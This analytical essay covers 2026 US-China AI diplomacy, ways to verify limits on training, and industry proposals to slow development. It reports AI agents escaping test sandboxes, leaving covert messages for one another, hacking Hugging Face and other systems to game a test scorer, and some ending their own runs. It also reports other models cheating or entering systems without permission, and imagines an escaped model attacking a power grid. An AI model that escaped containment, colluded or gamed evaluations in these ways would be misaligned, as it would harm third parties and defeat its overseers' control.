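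In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment. Both incidents would qualify if the channel covers any loss of control over an advanced model. Neither clearly qualifies if it covers only serious harm that crosses a border, because Hugging Face is an American company and K3 was cheating on a test. A low threshold could bring in so many reports that officials stop reading them closely, but a high one would leave them with no practice before the first emergency.

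Suppose a model escapes from Northgate, the invented Californian company, and copies itself onto rented servers, some of them in Guangdong. There it starts breaking into a power company's network. Chinese engineers see an attack coming from American software, and their government could easily conclude that the American armed forces were behind it. A quick warning might prevent that mistake and help the engineers stop the model.

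Neither government can warn the other about an incident until it learns of it. Before Washington could send that warning, Northgate would have to notice the escape and report it to federal officials. The state laws give developers days to report a critical incident, though California allows only 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those reports go to state or local authorities, who would still have to alert Washington. China's cybersecurity rules give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a major incident.

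Chinese officials would then have to believe the warning, even though a government that had launched a cyberattack could also claim that a model had escaped. Technical evidence, such as a description of how the model was getting into networks, would make an honest warning more convincing and more useful. But China would also learn something about an unreleased American model from that evidence, so American officials would be tempted to leave it out.

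### What nuclear agreements specify

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The real hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, was a teleprinter link. The two governments signed a memorandum on the equipment, the cable route and each side's duty to keep its end working. They did not define an emergency, because the line was for leaders who could judge whether a situation was urgent enough to use it.

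An accident-notification agreement is a closer match, because it is meant to make a government report bad news about itself. The best-known example is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The United States and China both belong to it. A member must give notice if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The convention also lists what the notice must contain, including the time, place and nature of the accident. The AI channel has no published equivalent of either provision.

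Radiation can reveal a nuclear accident that a government has not reported. Swedish monitors detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. An escaped AI model might leave no trace that foreigners could recognise, so the United States and China would each find it much harder to know whether the other was reporting honestly.

Even a well-designed crisis line fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. That may be why *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) emphasises regular contact. Officials who had exchanged test messages every week would at least know each other's names. At the Washington summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication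 between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a runaway model's actions looked like a military attack, the armed forces would probably need to hear about it as soon as the diplomats did.

Rivalry is one reason for having the channel, because governments that distrust each other are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Accidents with American models that summer gave officials another reason, which would have existed even without China.

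### The statement on military decisions

Bessent described the agreement on military AI in three ways in one television interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that superintelligence makes, that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first description covers an automatic gun on a ship, while the other two might cover only the decision to go to war. Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

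No published text shows which version the presidents accepted. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. According to China's readout, Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. A later president or general secretary could deny that the agreement existed.

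"Involved" is as vague as "major". American forces reportedly used AI to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. An officer who spent one minute on each would need almost 17 hours to review them all. If the officer approved the whole list at once, a human would still have been involved. A draft agreement in Geneva had required a person to verify such targets, but American diplomats helped to remove that requirement two months before Shenzhen. They probably meant a much weaker kind of involvement than the phrase suggests.

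Checking the pledge would be even harder. An inspector examining a drone could not tell whether its software needs a person's permission to strike, and the army could change the software afterwards. The records that might show who approved a strike are among a military's most closely guarded secrets. The 2024 nuclear statement is also hard to check, but it covers one rare decision that both governments already reserve for their leaders. AI helps armies with thousands of smaller decisions a day, and an army may act faster if it lets machines make them.

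The pledge could still be useful because an American officer, and perhaps a Chinese one, can cite it when someone proposes to remove a human check. It would be more useful if both governments published it.

### Trump against rules, Xi for coordination

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation meant to control superintelligence and would not allow it, BigGo Finance reports. In September, just after agreeing to the alert system, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These positions are compatible with the talks, because an alert system places no limit on American developers and "minimum guardrails" can mean whatever the president will accept.

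Xi sounds more cautious. He told Trump in Washington that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Four days later, China's foreign ministry said it wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and was ready to continue talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. But the published accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings include no proposal from Xi to limit what developers may build or release.

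"Coordination" also has a commercial meaning. If the two countries stopped guarding against each other, American chip controls would be the first thing to end. China News Service reported that China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups when the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi may well worry about losing control of AI, but he would have reason to ask for coordination even if he didn't, because China has fewer advanced chips and more to gain from access to foreign technology.

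### Why rivals talk

The talks give the United States a chance to reduce one kind of danger without slowing its companies. Bessent wants to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expects the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. American officials also worry about Chinese open-weight models that attackers can download. Moonshot and DeepSeek do not answer to an American regulator, so persuading their government is one of the few ways to influence how they test their models. Asia Times also reports that intellectual property protection was near the top of the agenda for September, presumably because of the distillation accusations.

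The talks give China recognition as the other AI power. Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest to fear that Beijing was pulling ahead. The talks also give Chinese officials a regular opportunity to complain about chip controls, and they might give Chinese developers better tests for dangers that China's regulator mostly leaves to voluntary standards.

The talks would be less useful if each side used them mainly to look responsible. Even if the talks fail, Trump can point to them to answer voters who want AI safety, while opposing regulation at home, and Xi can tell developing countries that China is the reasonable party.

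Whether talks can change the race itself depends on which mathematical model best describes it. In Gan's game, promises without monitoring change nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, diplomacy could do more when the danger is in a middle range, because the outcome then depends on what each competitor expects of the other, and officials who meet often could shift those expectations. Even then, each side must be able to detect cheating quickly.

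### Counting chips and checking training runs

A warning line needs little verification, but an agreement to limit or pause the training of new models would need a lot, because either country could gain a great deal by secretly breaking it.

| Check | What is feasible now | What a state would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Counting advanced chips | Fairly good records of new chips from TSMC, poor ones of smuggled chips and those made in China | Its total computing power, including that of its armed forces and spies |
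| Inspecting data centres | Satellites can find the largest sites. Visits are technically simple but need the host's consent. | Locations, customers and physical weak points |
| Checking training runs | Mostly research proposals | Training methods, data and perhaps the model itself |

Chips are the easiest place to start because few factories can make good ones. Each government would declare how many it had and where they were, and inspectors would check serial numbers in a random sample of buildings against the list. The count would have to be very accurate. The agreement might, for example, ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. A run of that size would take one Nvidia H200 chip roughly 1.5 million days at 40% of its rated speed for 8-bit numbers, so 10,000 undeclared chips could finish it in about five months, and 100,000 in about two weeks.

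If inspectors lost track of 2% of the roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, the missing chips could complete a forbidden training run in about four months. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so the number of chips that inspectors could safely overlook would shrink every year.

Satellites would detect large sites more easily than small ones. A site with 100,000 H200 chips draws around 150 megawatts, including its servers and cooling, and needs heavy power lines that are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 draws about 15 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Electricity records might reveal it, if the host country shared them honestly.

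Inspectors who have found the chips still need a way to check what they are being used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would take a sample of chips, repeat short stretches of the recorded training, and check whether the fingerprints matched. If a developer had trained a larger model than it declared, its record would not account for some of the fingerprints. Today's chips were not built for this, and somebody would have to design a version that neither government could tamper with.

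A pause would also be hard to verify, because data centres would presumably go on serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers from outside. Inspectors could limit how fast groups of chips exchange data, which would make most large training runs much slower, but they would then have to check the cables as well as the chips.

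### What each side would have to show

A government that feared sabotage of its AI projects would hesitate to say where its chips were, because a complete list of data centres would also be a list of targets. The United States would have more to declare because it has several times as much computing power as China. China would have to reveal how good its own chips are and perhaps how many restricted chips it had smuggled in, which could lead to tighter export controls.

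Each side would also distrust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied existed. At the time, members of Congress were proposing to make chips report their location. Even if a treaty required it, a device that reported a Shanghai chip's activity to American inspectors would be very close to what the regulator feared.

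Arms control offers a partial model for inspecting AI without exposing secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can cover sensitive equipment during an inspection if it shows in another way that it is complying. An AI inspector might similarly measure a building's power use and internal network traffic without reading any data. To check a training run, inspectors could repeat it in a sealed facility that both governments had checked, and only the verdict would leave the facility. The measurements could begin fairly soon, but the sealed facility needs hardware and software that both governments trust, most of which they would have to build.

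The American and Chinese governments could take some steps together while revealing almost nothing to each other. They could run the same safety test on the same open-weight model and compare results, as the British and American institutes already do. They could also agree on a scale for incidents, exchange the names of officials on duty and rehearse a false alarm. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that California could try cooperation first if the federal government was slow. Most American frontier developers are in the state, which already receives their incident reports, but it cannot make a treaty or inspect a Chinese data centre.

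These steps would show whether the two governments can keep a small promise. They would not verify a pause, which would require much more of both governments. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could finish a training run in five months, so inspectors who visited every six months might arrive after it was over.

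## The 2026 proposals to slow development and the White House accord

Inspections of training runs would be useful only if developers or governments had agreed to slow down. In September 2026, the heads of several leading American developers said they wanted a slower pace, two months after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model working through one task, ran in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on the test found ways onto the internet and left messages for one another in a software store they could all reach. They then broke into Hugging Face,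 as well as an application on another cloud service and part of OpenAI's own research network, though nobody had told them to attack any of these.

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, not the one or two that earlier accounts had suggested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used the message board.

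The agents were trying to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They put most of their remaining effort into making the answers look legitimate to the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others. The investigators saw few attempts to deceive people.

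OpenAI supervised its agents poorly. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, and it did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. One OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious those findings were. These failures could also have happened at a company with no foreign rival.

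Under their agreement, OpenAI allowed METR to investigate the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the safeguards, the extent of the breach or the quality of OpenAI's response. Almost all the data came from one week in July, although agents had been using message boards since May. Within those limits, METR's access was unusually good. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and METR took no payment.

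Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, complained that OpenAI's report left out details and gave Sam Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). METR's president testified to the subcommittee on 30 September at a hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

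### Amodei's three steps

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives.

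On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower AI development for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, but the damage he describes would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

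Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

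The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outsiders such as METR lasting access, similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledges that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support.
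3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it promised to take whatever others did. It asked governments to impose the same duty on its competitors. The limits on speed are in the other two steps, which are requests. An evaluator based at Anthropic might find that the company was moving too fast, but the commitment does not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

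### China as rival and partner

Amodei's plan would restrict China's access to computing power but also rely on its cooperation. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expected these measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026). But he also wrote in the essay that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

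Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that this was contradictory. It is not strictly contradictory, because Amodei's argument that a lead buys time explains how American companies could slow down first, and Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for an agreement. But China would have to help slow frontier development while the United States tried to push China further behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a trailing state may keep racing because it sees a chance to overtake. An agreement that removed this chance would have to offer China something else.

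Two days after the essay, China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, ABC News reported. Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Both objected much more to how the plan treated China than to the idea of slowing down. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI.

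### The other companies and the White House

The four biggest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed, promised outside evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI, and said that the company might not go public in 2026 because of the safety situation (凤凰网, *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁*, 2026). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined them, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed.

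These endorsements committed the companies to little because none of them set a speed. They still suggest that the companies did not think their American competitors would welcome a slowdown only as a chance to overtake them, since agreeing in public would then have been risky. Such announcements could also change what the companies expect of one another, and those expectations can decide the outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

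President Trump rejected the idea. He argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. Two days after the essay, he wrote, "We are leading China, and all others". ABC News reported that Trump had consulted Huang.

David Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied that the companies should slow down if they wanted to, but "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused them of wanting to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel". He said they already had good commercial reasons for caution, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial that agrees with Sacks, quotes his reply at length.

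Sacks was partly right, since OpenAI delayed training after the attack and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any law requiring it to. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. But Hugging Face was harmed by a test of a model that OpenAI was not selling, so customers' preferences did little to protect it. Product liability also deters a company less when the possible damage far exceeds what the company could pay.

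### Whether companies should set their own pace

Other critics wanted much stricter control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf thinks all of Anthropic's proposals would benefit the company, and that it would revise any that hindered it.

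Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks tolerate them only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An AI company that invites its own evaluators can dismiss them. Pay is another problem, because Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply to work there. If the company's investors raise the evaluators' pay to match, the evaluators will be less independent. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

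METR's investigation partly supports this criticism. OpenAI chose what the investigators could examine and excluded several of the questions that mattered most to the public. But the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and without access they might not have learned that hundreds of agents were involved. Karpf's argument therefore supports making access compulsory and paying evaluators from public money or a common levy more than it supports doing without evaluators. Amodei also wants governments to make access compulsory.

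### What the companies signed

On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, whose chief executive had backed the slowdown, was not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

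1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

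Such layers might have helped in July if OpenAI had already had them. A separate checking team might have recognised the message board in late May as a failure of containment. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the attack (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee might have heard those warnings. The provision on unintended hacking was also relevant to other signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

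| | Amodei's September plan | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Limit on speed | Developers in democracies would agree on one, with government help | None |
| Enforcement | Governments would require embedded evaluators | None, though Trump called it "morally binding" |
| Future law | Needed for parts of the plan | "May eventually make sense" |

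The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine. In Bovens's terms, the board committee is a forum because it can question and dismiss managers, but it answers to the company's owners. The accord gives people outside the company whom a model might harm no right to an explanation. Audits could still make models safer, although in Gan's calibration they do not slow a race.

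### Why Trump preferred the accord

An international agreement would have bound the United States as well as China, and Trump repeatedly said the country that leads in AI "wins". The accord let him respond to the summer's frightening events without slowing American companies. He compared it to a constitution, praised the industry's "self-policing" and promised not to "stifle" the technology. Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, which implied little else was needed. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

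Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), days after he and Xi had agreed in Washington on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Trump was willing to exchange warnings with China but unwilling to accept limits. Before the summit, Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told the Associated Press (republished by ABC News) that a formal agreement might be almost impossible, but that the two presidents could help simply by acknowledging that AI posed risks to both countries.

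The accord cannot have caused OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI confirmed that decision the day before the signing. In November, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but those requirements had also begun before the accord, in August. The accord may have made such requirements harder to abandon, but the best-documented examples of restraint came before it.

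Anthropic has presented its later measures as steps towards legislation. In November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for AI laws and lists voluntary actions Anthropic had taken towards them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles: risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The accord overlaps with the first three and omits the last two.

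### How to measure speed

A limit on the speed of AI development needs a measure that every company accepts. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both use the number of operations in a training run, which a regulator can estimate from the chips used and the training time. But any fixed limit on operations will eventually be too high, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. A rule might instead cap the share of computing power that a company uses to develop new capabilities, as Gan's common rule does.

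A limit on what models can do would be closer to what people fear, but it would rely on test scores, and the Hugging Face attack began with agents trying to fool a scorer. If a high score meant a delay, a company would also have a reason to choose tests that understate what its model can do. A speed limit of this kind would therefore need embedded evaluators, because somebody outside the company would have to run the tests or watch them closely.

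### What stood in the way of a slowdown

Trump cited China as his reason for rejecting regulation, and there is no good evidence that he was insincere. He had used the argument for years and kept using it when the largest American developers were asking for a slower pace. But the administration had other reasons too. It disliked regulation on principle and was still fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's designation, which an appeals court had upheld four days before the signing. None of the points in Sacks's reply depended on China.

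Competition law was an obstacle to the second step. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to release models more slowly would look much like that. Safety is a weak defence, as the Supreme Court showed in 1978 when it struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Common testing standards are much easier to defend, and the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to write some.

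The administration could have greatly reduced this obstacle. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a proposed agreement, though private parties could still sue. Congress could also limit the pace of AI development by law, which would require no agreement between companies. Existing law alone does not explain the outcome, because the White House trusted the companies to audit themselves but did not help them agree on a pace.

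The cost of slowing down probably mattered to the companies at least as much as competition with China. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a personal assistant and other products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that slowed down alone would have lost customers first to its American competitors, which had better models than Chinese companies did. OpenAI still accepted some delay, and Altman postponed its sale of shares until the company could make "confident safety decisions".

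Distrust of the companies was less of an obstacle to a slowdown than it seems. Karpf wants the government to enforce stricter rules, and nothing in his criticism supports faster development. In Congress, distrust of OpenAI led to an investigation, and it could have become an argument for a legal limit on the pace of development if the president had wanted one.

China's participation matters much more to a long pause than to a modest slowdown. Under a common rule, American companies could have used part of their lead for extra testing, but a year-long pause would let Chinese developers catch up unless they paused too. Amodei accepts this limit, and in December he backed a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). He also doubted that such an agreement would last, and preferred national regulation,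 chip controls and limits on distillation (EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026)).

The US government has since adopted one of the restrictions on China that Amodei requested. In November the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, though the Megaspeed scandal probably contributed more to that decision than his essay did. The government has not adopted his proposed limit on the speed of American developers.
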